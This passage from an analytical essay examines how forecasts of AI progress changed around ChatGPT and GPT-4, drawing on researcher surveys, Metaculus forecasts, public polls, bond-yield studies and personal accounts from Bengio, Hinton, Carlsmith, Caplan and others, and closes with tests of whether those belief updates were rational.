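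With effects this large, 2047 and 2116 deserve little weight as forecasts. The change since 2022 is more reliable because the wording stayed the same. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from all respondents in 2022. For occupations, Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who supplied years and found that chance would produce one this large only about 0.5% of the time.

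The 2022 survey covered researchers who had published at two conferences. The 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal, which brought in about four times as many people. Grace and colleagues report that this had no notable effect on opinion. A change in who chose to answer is harder to rule out. Only 17% of the researchers invited in 2022 replied, and only 45 of some 740 respondents had also taken part in 2016. The surveys therefore compare mostly different people, and researchers whom ChatGPT had excited or alarmed may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about the future of AI.

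### Forecasts for particular tasks

The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Because a year had passed between the surveys, the average expected wait must have shrunk by about two years. By contrast, in the six years between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for the median task moved three years later, by Alexander's count.

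A one-year shift is still much smaller than a 13-year one. This is partly because respondents expected nearly all these tasks within about a decade, and a task six years away can't move 13 years closer. People may also have revised a vague impression of the distant future more freely than their estimates for tasks they could picture.

The 2022 survey answers were inaccurate even about what AI could do at the time. Respondents expected AI to play poker at the level of a World Series winner in 2027, but an AI called Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. Alexander asked judges which tasks AI had achieved by 2023, and they credited ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, with five that no system had done before. Respondents had expected three of these to take four or five years, explaining an AI's moves in a computer game to take nine, and giving good answers to questions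 with no definite correct answer to take ten.

Judging such tasks is subjective, and some respondents may have assumed that a question about an old achievement was asking about something harder. That doesn't explain their answers on the five ChatGPT tasks. OpenAI had been selling models with similar abilities for months, so a researcher who had tried them should at least have expected some of the five within a year or two. Most respondents worked on other parts of AI, and this evidence suggests that the typical one was closer to the newcomer than to the informed reader.

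### Metaculus

Metaculus publishes its forecasts daily, which makes them more useful for dating a change. Two of its most popular questions ask when the first general AI will be publicly known. The easier one requires a single system to be mistaken for a person in a Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and on a test of ambiguous pronouns, and learn an old Atari game from under 100 hours of play. The harder one requires a system to pass a tougher Turing test, give expert-level answers in many subjects, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a scale model from parts, which a language model could not do without a robot.

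| When | Median, easier question | Median, harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 to 2055 | about 50 years away |
| After GPT-3 | 2033 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |

Alexander wrote in June 2023 that the forecast date for the easier question fell by about 20 years after GPT-3, rose again by about 15, and plunged around April 2022, when Google announced PaLM. It then stayed about the same, and neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had much effect. He thought the forecasters had overreacted to GPT-3 and then reversed themselves for almost no reason. The wait of many months for GPT-4 could justify some of the reversal, but hardly 15 years.

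Online commenters interpreted the series in several ways. One fitted a straight line to the forecasts made from 2022 onwards and found that the predicted date was getting earlier by 16 years per year, which would have put general AI at 31 October 2023. Another saw a single steep drop in early 2022, followed by a flat or slightly falling line. A third thought the data were too noisy to place the break in a particular month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021.

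The dated readings in the table mostly support Alexander. The easier question stood at 2028 a month before ChatGPT, so most of the fall had already happened. His account needs one correction, because the further fall of two years, to the median of January 2026 that The Decoder later reported, was large for someone making plans, even though it barely shows on a graph that starts at 2055. The remaining wait roughly halved, from between five and six years to about two and a half, while only about eight months passed.

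On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate the probability of human-level AI before 2040. According to the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), their forecast rose and fell until early 2022, climbed steeply from January to June of that year, and climbed again after ChatGPT. By autumn 2023 it was consistently above 95%. The January start suggests that PaLM cannot explain the whole change, and the second climb is further evidence that ChatGPT moved these forecasters.

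After ChatGPT, the forecast date for the harder question moved from 2040 to 2031 in about two years, much more than the date for the easier question. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi looked for changes within 15 days of major releases in 2023 and 2024. The easier question's date typically moved earlier around a release, while the harder question's date showed no clear change and, if anything, moved later. This is compatible with the nine-year fall because their sample began after ChatGPT and they took the median change across releases, which would miss one or two large drops or a steady drift between releases.

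For the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 release dates, from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. For each one, they recorded which way the median on the harder question moved between 15 trading days before the release and 15 trading days after.

| Release dates | Forecast moved earlier | Forecast moved later |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to December 2023 | 5 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 4 |
| 2025 | 9 | 7 |

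The counts give totals for each period, not the direction of the move for ChatGPT, GPT-4 or o1-preview individually. In 2024 and 2025 together, the forecast date moved earlier around 12 releases and later around 11. By this count, which ignores the size of each move, reasoning models did not start another run of moves in one direction like that of 2022. Forecasters who had already taken in a decade's worth of good news may have had less left to surprise them.

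Metaculus has a version of the survey's sampling problem. Over 600 people were forecasting on the easier question at the start of 2023, and over 1,500 were by the end of 2024. If people who expect AI soon are more likely to join after a famous release, the median moves even if nobody changes their mind. Old forecasts also stay in the pool until the forecasters return to update them. Metaculus's skill on other questions may not carry over to AI. Alexander cites an analysis in which it beat a simple statistical rule by less on 56 AI questions than on its questions in general.

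### The general public

Polls from before and after ChatGPT mostly measured feelings. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned. In mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were. By early August 2023, 52% were more concerned, and the share who were more excited had dropped from 15% to 10%. Each poll had over 10,000 respondents, so the 14-point rise was not chance.

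Most Americans had not yet tried ChatGPT at the time of the December poll. The change in concern came over the following months, when GPT-4, rival chatbots and two widely reported open letters about the dangers of AI also appeared. Concern is also a poor measure of people's timelines, because someone can become more worried about AI without expecting it to advance faster.

In the 2023 AIMS survey, run by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, the median respondent expected sentient AI within five years, and one in five thought that some AI was already sentient. People were also more inclined to see minds in AI systems than they had been in the institute's 2021 survey. Because the surveys were two years apart, this change can't be attributed to any single release.

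### Why bond yields might move

Investors back their beliefs with money, and their trades can be dated exactly. The share price of a company such as Nvidia mainly reflects its expected profits, so economists interested in AI's effect on the whole economy look at government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding the bond until the government repays it.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who doubt that they will be alive. In either case a borrower has to offer more interest. In a simple version of the theory, the yield after inflation is roughly

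r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. The annual chance of an event after which savings no longer matter, such as human extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs money, is δ. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the yield. Greater uncertainty about growth lowers the yield, because people save more as a precaution.

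Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell, although in this simple theory investors who had come to believe in transformative AI should have pushed them up.

### Thirty release dates

The 30 release dates cover the main models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. They began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain the early fall, since outside testers often have a model early, but something other than the release could also have caused it.

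Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often a fall like this would occur by chance. In one test they repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of randomly chosen trading days, matching the number of real releases in each year. In another they kept the spacing of the releases and shifted the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The shifting test allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's, but it has less power and leaves out the releases after early July 2025.

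They also used the Metaculus movements described above to divide the releases into 17 "faster" ones, around which forecasters moved the date of general AI earlier, and 13 "slower" ones. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds.

| Releases and test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|
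| All 30, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30, sliding | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 faster, sliding | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 slower, sliding | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, the evidence is borderline for all releases together and fairly good for the faster ones. Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether yields fell more when forecasters changed their forecasts more. For ten-year bonds, the rank correlation was 0.50 with the shorter window and 0.15 with the longer one.

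There are several reasons for caution. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which gave investors a much more obvious reason to want safe bonds in March 2023. The results hold without that date, but omitting some combinations of two or three dates makes them statistically insignificant. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around the release dates than around random ones, which is strange if investors were learning something important about AI.

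An earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found that yields moved by ordinary amounts around releases in 2023 and 2024, but more often down than up. For ten-year bonds, measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, the probability of movements this consistent in direction arising by chance was 0.03, and the probability of movements this large was 0.34. Andrews and Farboodi had expected the opposite, because important news should move yields a lot and there is no reason for all of it to move them in the same direction.

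The consistent direction is hard to explain if investors are updating rationally. Someone who knows that releases tend to lower yields should buy bonds before the next one, which should make the pattern disappear. It could persist if investors raised yields a little during every week without a release, or if each release surprised them, though thirty surprises in one direction would be a lot.

The fall also implies very large changes of belief if taken literally. Using a model close to the formula above, Andrews and Farboodi estimate that an average release lowered γg + δ by 0.098 percentage points. If γ is 2, that means a drop of 0.049 points in expected annual growth, or of 0.098 points in the annual chance of extinction or abundance. Over 30 releases, the total is about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of annual probability. They regard the model's assumptions as implausible and discuss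 other assumptions under which good news about AI lowers yields. Wealthy shareholders might save most of their gains and put some into bonds. People who own bonds but few shares might expect to lose income to AI. Faster growth might also make the government's debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved.

### Open models

The sample of 30 leaves out most open models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds them, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models released up to August 2025. Relative to trend, yields on 30-year bonds were 13 to 18 basis points lower 15 trading days after a closed release and 11 to 15 basis points higher after an open one. With both kinds together, the effect was close to zero.

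News about AI's abilities doesn't easily explain this, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts shifted in similar ways around both. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit, or that open models lead more companies to borrow and invest. He also found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back, which weakens the most interesting result in Andrews and Farboodi's paper. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around releases that brought the date forward, but the result was less statistically significant.

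The increase after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some of Björkegren's checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Part of the difference could also be a coincidence of dates, because a few dozen overlapping windows cover much of the period.

Even a clean result would leave much about investors' beliefs unclear. Extinction and abundance have the same effect on yields, so bond prices can't show which one investors expect. A rise in expected growth can cancel out a fall in the perceived chance of extinction, leaving yields unchanged. Bond prices reflect the beliefs and needs of the people who trade bonds, and they don't directly show when those people expect either outcome. They also can't show which of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1 changed investors' expectations the most.

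### A year apart

AI Impacts ran its second survey just after the steepest rise in Metaculus forecasters' confidence. The researchers it surveyed gave 2060 as the date for machines that could do every task, almost exactly the same as six years earlier. On 31 October 2022, the forecast for the harder Metaculus question was 2040. The criteria for that question are less demanding than doing every task, but Metaculus forecasters expected AI to beat people at everything only one to five years after meeting them. Adding those years gives a date between 2041 and 2045, at least 15 years before the researchers' date.

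Cotra and Lifland, who both study AI timelines closely, had also changed their views by the end of that summer. General forecasting skill was not enough to prompt such a change, since at the end of October the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists.

The researchers' answers changed between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. There was no survey between those dates, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the public argument about them mattered most. The researchers' new date was 2047, close to the date Metaculus forecasts had implied a month before ChatGPT came out.

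## What people who changed their minds said had changed them

Surveys and forecasts show when opinions changed but little about why. In 2023 several well-known people explained in interviews and essays why they now expected powerful AI sooner, or feared it more. Some described a fact that had surprised them, such as a machine's ability to explain a joke. Others described what it was like to use a model, or an argument they had known for years but had only now taken seriously.

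These reasons have different implications for how much a release should have changed people's beliefs. A surprising fact is evidence, but an argument isn't an observation, so it has no likelihood ratio. An argument can still justify a large change of mind, because nobody has worked out everything that follows from what they already know.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio gives one of the fullest accounts in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found prompts that made it incoherent. This fitted his view that such models lacked deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to bring into neural networks. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He decided the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected at all. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in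 reasoning. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but he now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio also wrote that probably nothing fundamental had changed in the design of these models, apart from more computing power and longer training or better data. That was news to him because he had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients these models didn't have, and GPT-4 had improved at reasoning without them. He was therefore closer to the reader who expected an early plateau, for whom GPT-4 had a likelihood ratio of about 3, than to the informed reader, for whom it was 1.5.

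Bengio also gave a reason that outsiders could not check. For over two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that might supply the missing reasoning. If scaling had narrowed the gap to human-level AI and his method could close the rest, it might be near.

These reasons still don't easily explain a change this large. Suppose he had given human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years, and his new range raised that to 95%. His odds would have gone from 1:4 to 19:1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 76. Even for a newcomer, the ratio for a system like GPT-4 was only about 10, and that was on the somewhat different question of whether scaling works. Most of the change probably came from abandoning an old estimate that he had never examined closely. He writes that he had accepted the arguments common among AI researchers for thinking human-level AI was far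 off.

Bengio had already encountered the argument for catastrophe in a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of machines whose aims differ from their own. He understood the argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for his own career, and he went on "looking the other way". The danger had seemed as distant as human-level AI, so he was consistent in treating it as urgent once he expected human-level AI sooner.

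Some of what alarmed Bengio in the spring of 2023 was new. AutoGPT, a program released then, turned a chatbot into an agent that set its own sub-goals and acted on the internet, at almost no cost. But when he read more about AI safety, he was most struck by the conclusion that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, which researchers in that field had been saying for years.

### Geoffrey Hinton

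Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in May 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, asked him what had changed. He named PaLM, whose ability to explain why a joke was funny had shocked him.

Hinton said in Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023) that he had been using jokes to test whether these systems understood anything. An older interview with Robinson, *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton*, supports this account. Soon after Wired magazine put him on its 2016 list of influential people, he told Robinson it might be "a very long time" before computers understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people. Explaining a joke is easier than understanding jokes as well as people do. But Hinton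 had named jokes as a hard case years before PaLM explained one, so PaLM's success is better evidence than if he had picked the test afterwards.

The dates suggest that the jokes were not enough to change his mind. In May 2023 he said he had used PaLM "a year or two ago". Time (2023) places his "slow eureka moment" in February 2023, before GPT-4's release and probably most of a year after he used PaLM. He realised then that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and just needed to be bigger.

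He gave two arguments for this. The first is about how much knowledge each connection in a network holds. Language models have about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion, yet Hinton estimated that a model knows thousands of times more than any one person. That is over 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection, and he inferred that the models have a better way of getting information into their connections.

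This inference is weaker than it looks. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times the number of words a person hears in 20 years at 20,000 words a day (about 150 million). With that much more text, a model can acquire far more knowledge than a person while learning much less from each word.

The other argument is that copies of a model can share what they learn far faster than people can. A company can run thousands of identical copies, let each learn from different data, and average the changes to their connections, so that every copy benefits from what all have learned. People can't do this because no two brains are wired alike. They have to put what they know into words, and Hinton estimated that this carries hundreds of bits a second, compared with trillions for the machines.

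The abstract of a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023) develops the comparison without mentioning any language model. Hinton had considered building computers that work more like brains, using far less power and exploiting the quirks of their own circuits. When such a machine breaks, its knowledge is lost, and a newer machine can learn from an older one only by imitating it. He also knew of no way to train such hardware that scaled nearly as well as backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error.

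In 2016, digital machines could already share what they learned, and Hinton had already considered the other half of the case, telling Robinson that backpropagation, the learning rule in neural networks, might be better than the brain's. If so, a trillion connections could be enough to exceed the brain. In September 2017 he was still hoping for a different rule. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* carries a report from that month in which he called himself "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation. By 2023 he was giving much more weight to the possibility he had described to Robinson years earlier.

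The success of language models was a good reason for that, since they all learn by backpropagation and no brain-like method had come close. But the evidence had been building since before GPT-3. GPT-4 may have strengthened Hinton's view, though it can't have started the change in February unless he had heard about it privately. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports Hinton saying in May that models like GPT-4 were starting to show common sense.

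Hinton's argument about sharing also bears more on how far AI could surpass people than on when it will catch up. His estimate of the danger had little to do with either question. When Lazarus pressed him for the chance that AI would wipe out billions of people, he answered that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50%.

### Joe Carlsmith

Carlsmith reported that the facts hardly surprised him. He knew about the scaling laws, had no theory of why they would stop holding, and expected language models to improve quickly. Yet when he first tried one of the newest models, he writes, his gut reacted as if to a "fire alarm". A friend called this "noticing your non-confusion", meaning that he already had the information but his gut feelings had not reflected it.

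His clearest example is a paper from April 2023 about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. The paper made him feel more likely to be living in a simulation. Months earlier, a friend had told him that intelligent agents would soon live in simulations, and he had agreed without hesitation. He concluded that his gut feelings had involved an avoidable mistake.

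Carlsmith trusts his later self partly because it has more data, and partly because it may have realised something he had only believed before. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. He thinks understanding words like "superintelligence" takes a lot of the soldier's kind of knowledge.

He had found such a gap in his own numbers. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Dividing the first by the second gives 7.7%, which implies he would be about 92% confident of a good outcome once such AI existed. When he imagined facing such machines, which nobody had built, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he more than doubled the 5% soon after the report came out.

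Feelings can overreact up close, as in Carlsmith's example of the flying phobia, but he adds that they can also underreact. People get used to things fast, and a machine that passes a coding interview may not seem like the frightening thing they had imagined, because they encounter it in ordinary surroundings. Carlsmith wants the rule to work both ways, so if his future self turns out to be less afraid, he should take that as seriously as if he were more afraid.

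His rule seems sound for judging how bad an outcome would be, but much less sound for judging how likely it is. The soldier knows what a casualty means but may have no better idea than the journalist of who will win the war. An hour with GPT-4 can make a clever machine easy to imagine, but it gives little information about when progress will slow down.

People can reasonably become more worried even when everything goes as they expected. Carlsmith takes an example from Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile downstream. When they find no sign there, they know there is a waterfall, and their estimate rises to 10%. Someone who expected AI to keep improving can become more worried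 in the same way when it does, but a jump from 8% to 50% would need another explanation.

### Bryan Caplan's exams

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had documented his expectations better than most, by writing them down and betting on them. In January 2023 he graded ChatGPT's answers to his latest labour economics midterm and gave it a D. He wrote in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that the result reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts picked out the best examples, and that he trusted his own grading more than anything he had read from fans.

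He then made a bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI. By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. If it gets an A on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500; otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan $500. Caplan explained in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold, and that the excitement about AI looked to him like mass hysteria.

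| Date | Model | Exam | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | ChatGPT | Labour economics | 31 out of 100 | D |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | The same exam | 73 out of 100 | A |
| April 2023 | GPT-4 | A new course on public policy | 74 out of 90 | A |

In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He didn't concede the bet, but he gave himself only a 10–15% chance of winning, by luck.

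If Caplan's old forecast is read as giving each of the six exams an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As was 7/64, or 11%, and he was 89% likely to win the bet. Moving from 89% to 12.5% takes a likelihood ratio of 57. The true ratio is smaller, because a model that does well on one exam will probably do well on the rest. A very large change was still right on this question, because GPT-4 had already got an A on one exam and Caplan had bet against As on five of six by 2029.

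Caplan also suspected that GPT-4 had seen the first exam in training, since he had published it with its answers on his blog. Friends assured him that it had not, but in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe until he had touched the wounds. The April exam came from a course he had never taught before, so there were no old exams for GPT-4 to have learned from, and it got the highest score in the class.

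His error in January was to rely on the base rate alone. A 95% failure rate for new technologies is a reasonable starting point before looking at a particular one, but as a reader commented under the bet, someone who never goes further will be right 95% of the time and miss every technology that matters. By January there were two and a half years of published results on language models, and colleagues such as the economist Alex Tabarrok were telling him that AI could already beat most of their students.

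People who test a model themselves can also get an unrepresentative sample. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, an economist at the University of Rochester describes a similar trial with his own exam questions. ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4, and he concluded that his students could stop worrying. He and Caplan gave the same model different questions and graded the answers themselves. OpenAI's results on dozens of exams were a better guide than either trial, though Caplan had some reason to distrust examples chosen by a company.

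The change in Caplan's views stayed narrow. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wagered that world output will not exceed its previous peak by more than 30% in any year up to 2043, and in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he still scoffed at the idea of an AI catastrophe. These positions are consistent with his change of mind, because an A in labour economics is strong evidence about exam performance and much weaker evidence about economic growth.

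### People who had moved before ChatGPT

Barnett had changed sides himself. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, proposed a bet against people who thought there was a substantial chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. On 4 November 2022, 26 days before ChatGPT's release, Barnett announced that he would probably lose. He formally conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out, and Besiroglu followed in December. Someone who knew only the date of Barnett's concession would probably credit GPT-4 with changing his mind.

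In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the two bettors said his timelines had been too long. He had also chosen the bet's milestones without noticing that past trends, which were public when he offered the bet, already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot.

In a 2009 podcast, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, said that for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, he writes that he changed his mind "hard" once he saw the evidence that a revolution in generative AI was coming. He dates the change to "sometime during the pandemic". He then took a position at OpenAI to work on AI safety, while people ridiculed him for thinking GPT-3 was more than a parrot. The focus on GPT-3 supports his dating, since few people would still have been arguing about it after ChatGPT came out.

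Aaronson doesn't think any principle would have let him predict all this in 2009, but he blames himself for demanding proof only from people who expected dramatic change. When he said that AI might take thousands of years, he felt he was admitting ignorance, but in practice he was assuming that things would stay the same. In 2014 he wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, and supposed that the experts had a good reason.

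Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, commented on Aaronson's post that in 2010 researchers believed they understood learning reasonably well, and that their theory made the progress that followed look impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Anyone who trusted that theory should have changed their mind a great deal, but GPT-3 was already enough to prompt most of that change.

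### Sceptics who did not move

Bengio told The New Yorker Radio Hour that his friend Yann LeCun held the opposite view of the risk to him and Hinton. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He argued in 2023 that models trained on text learn too little about the physical world and cannot plan, so human-level AI would need a different design. He kept this view, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds AI with such a design.

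LeCun's position allows for a plateau that comes late, so GPT-4 did little to test it. The reasoning models of 2024 challenged it more directly because they were better at planning the steps of a solution, though mainly in mathematics and programming.

Some sceptics said what would change their minds. In the first comment under Aaronson's post, Mark Srednicki wrote that he had seen nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close. His test was whether an AI could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, given only the simple facts the proof needs. He added that ChatGPT hadn't even learned to multiply. AI systems have since proved harder theorems, but his exact test is hard to run because the proof is probably in the training data of any model trained on the web.

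Other sceptics make claims that no model release can settle. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling discusses a bet by the writer Freddie deBoer that the economy will remain basically normal through February 2029, judged by measures such as unemployment, wages and GDP. Like Caplan's bet on growth, it depends on how people use AI as well as on its capabilities.

The philosopher David Thorstad moved in the other direction. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad first put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five million and later thought that was too high. By the 1-in-x rule, his original estimate implied at most a 1-in-10,000 chance that he would ever raise it to 0.2%. Carlsmith suspects they really disagree about whether anyone can usefully estimate such a risk.

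### Memory and selection

People often don't know why they changed their minds, and they explain the change after they know how things turned out. Bengio wrote that he had expected human-level AI in "decades to centuries", but told a radio programme that he and most other researchers had expected it in perhaps 50 years. Fifty years falls within the first range, but moving from 50 years to 20 is a much smaller change than moving from centuries to 20 years.

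Hinton's explanation also varied with the interview. He cited the joke to Lazarus, and both the joke and the arguments about storage and sharing to Amanpour and Company. In a later conversation with Neil deGrasse Tyson, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said he had become nervous in early 2023 because digital intelligence might be better than the analogue kind. These accounts can all be true, but a reader of the first interview would conclude that a surprising fact had convinced him, and a reader of the last that an argument had. He also told Lazarus that he had believed in the brain's superiority for 49 of his 50 years in the field, which leaves out the doubt he had expressed to Robinson.

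Bengio says it is more comfortable to believe that one's work is good for humanity, and he thinks this helped him and others ignore the danger. The same bias could have delayed a justified change of mind until the evidence was too vivid to dismiss. Once people have publicly changed position, they may instead feel some pressure to remember the evidence as stronger than it was.

The press also distorts the picture. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. Reporters are also more interested in a famous scientist who has turned against his own invention than in one whose views haven't changed. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers changed their minds substantially, and 20% of them gave interviews, compared with 2% of the other 900. The public would hear from 20 people who had changed their minds and 18 who had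 not, and could easily conclude that half the field had changed its mind.

Someone about to join the British government's AI Safety Institute wrote in an online discussion that GPT-4 had lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 30% to 25%. The model's abilities had hardly surprised them and their timeline had not changed, but they had not expected governments to start taking AI seriously.

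## Neglected evidence or salience: the explanations tested

People who explained why they changed their minds in 2023 gave a mixture of reasons, and a survey average doesn't show which were common. Five explanations of that year's shift in opinion predict different things about who would change their minds, when, and whether they would change back.

| Explanation | Who moves | When | What happens next |
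|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of neglected evidence | People who could have used the earlier results and didn't | When something finally gets their attention | They stay, and later results bear them out |
| Overreaction to vividness and fluent text | Anyone who tries the chatbot, including informed readers | At vivid releases, whatever those contain | They drift back as the impression fades |
| First contact | Newcomers | On first use | They stay, and react less to the next release |
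| New evidence of other kinds | Informed readers as well | When news comes out about users, spending or experts' warnings | They stay unless that news changes |
| An occasion to think again | People who hadn't examined their estimate for years | Around any famous event | They stay, and some may move the other way |

People who neglected earlier evidence and people who had never encountered the field show the same late jump. They differ only in whether they had a reason to be following the field. A forecaster who was being paid to predict benchmark scores in the summer of 2022 had neglected evidence, but a nurse who first thought about language models that December had not.

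The last explanation comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who was then working at OpenAI. When the Metaculus date for general AI fell in the spring of 2022, he wrote in a comment, which Alexander quotes, that people sometimes change their forecasts because they have thought the arguments through. This often happens around a big release, because "splashy events cause people to revisit their timelines". Kokotajlo hadn't forecast on that question for about two years when he came back to it in April and May, tried to model the problem, and arrived at an earlier date. Little of the change came from recent results, or even from what he had learned at OpenAI. But a graph of his forecasts would show a fall in the weeks around PaLM's release, and anyone looking at it would attribute the fall to PaLM.

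The same person can both correct their neglect of old evidence and overreact to a vivid demonstration, because neglect is a fault in the old belief and vividness is a cause of the change. Suppose someone has read all the papers and should be 85% confident in the scaling hypothesis, but has never put the evidence together and would say 40%. An evening with ChatGPT moves them to 80%. Their odds have risen sixfold when the chatbot's abilities justified a factor of 1.1, so they have reacted far too strongly to ChatGPT, but they are also much closer to the right answer. If the same evening had moved them to 97%, they would have corrected their neglect and then overshot. The size of the jump isn't enough to distinguish these cases, which requires checking whether people moved back and how well their new beliefs matched later events.

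### Beliefs that go up and come down

Augenblick and Rabin's rule can be used to measure how much beliefs move back. If a person is rational, the sum of the squared changes in their probability p, (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² and so on, should on average equal the fall in their uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p).

Suppose someone is 30% confident in the scaling hypothesis, goes to 60% after trying ChatGPT and is back at 30% by the summer. The movement is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. Uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so this person has changed their mind a lot without learning anything on balance.

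The two quantities have to match on average because of how a single step works. If a belief goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The first factor on the right is known before the news arrives. The second averages zero because a rational person's next belief is, on average, equal to their current one.

Movement and the reduction in uncertainty need not match in any one case. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two coin tosses and hoping for two heads. Their belief starts at 25%, then goes to 50% if the first coin lands heads and to zero if it doesn't. A head followed by a tail produces a movement of 5/16, although the initial uncertainty was only 3/16 and the person updated rationally. A rational person's belief could also swing from 30% to 60% and back by chance. By one of Augenblick and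 Rabin's bounds, a belief would have to make fourteen such round trips before we could say that a rational person had less than a 5% chance of moving so much.

The test is much more powerful with many people and many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could account for. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half. Something similar may hold for AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of Metaculus's AI questions in which forecasts were less accurate where there were more updates, and where the updates were less informative.

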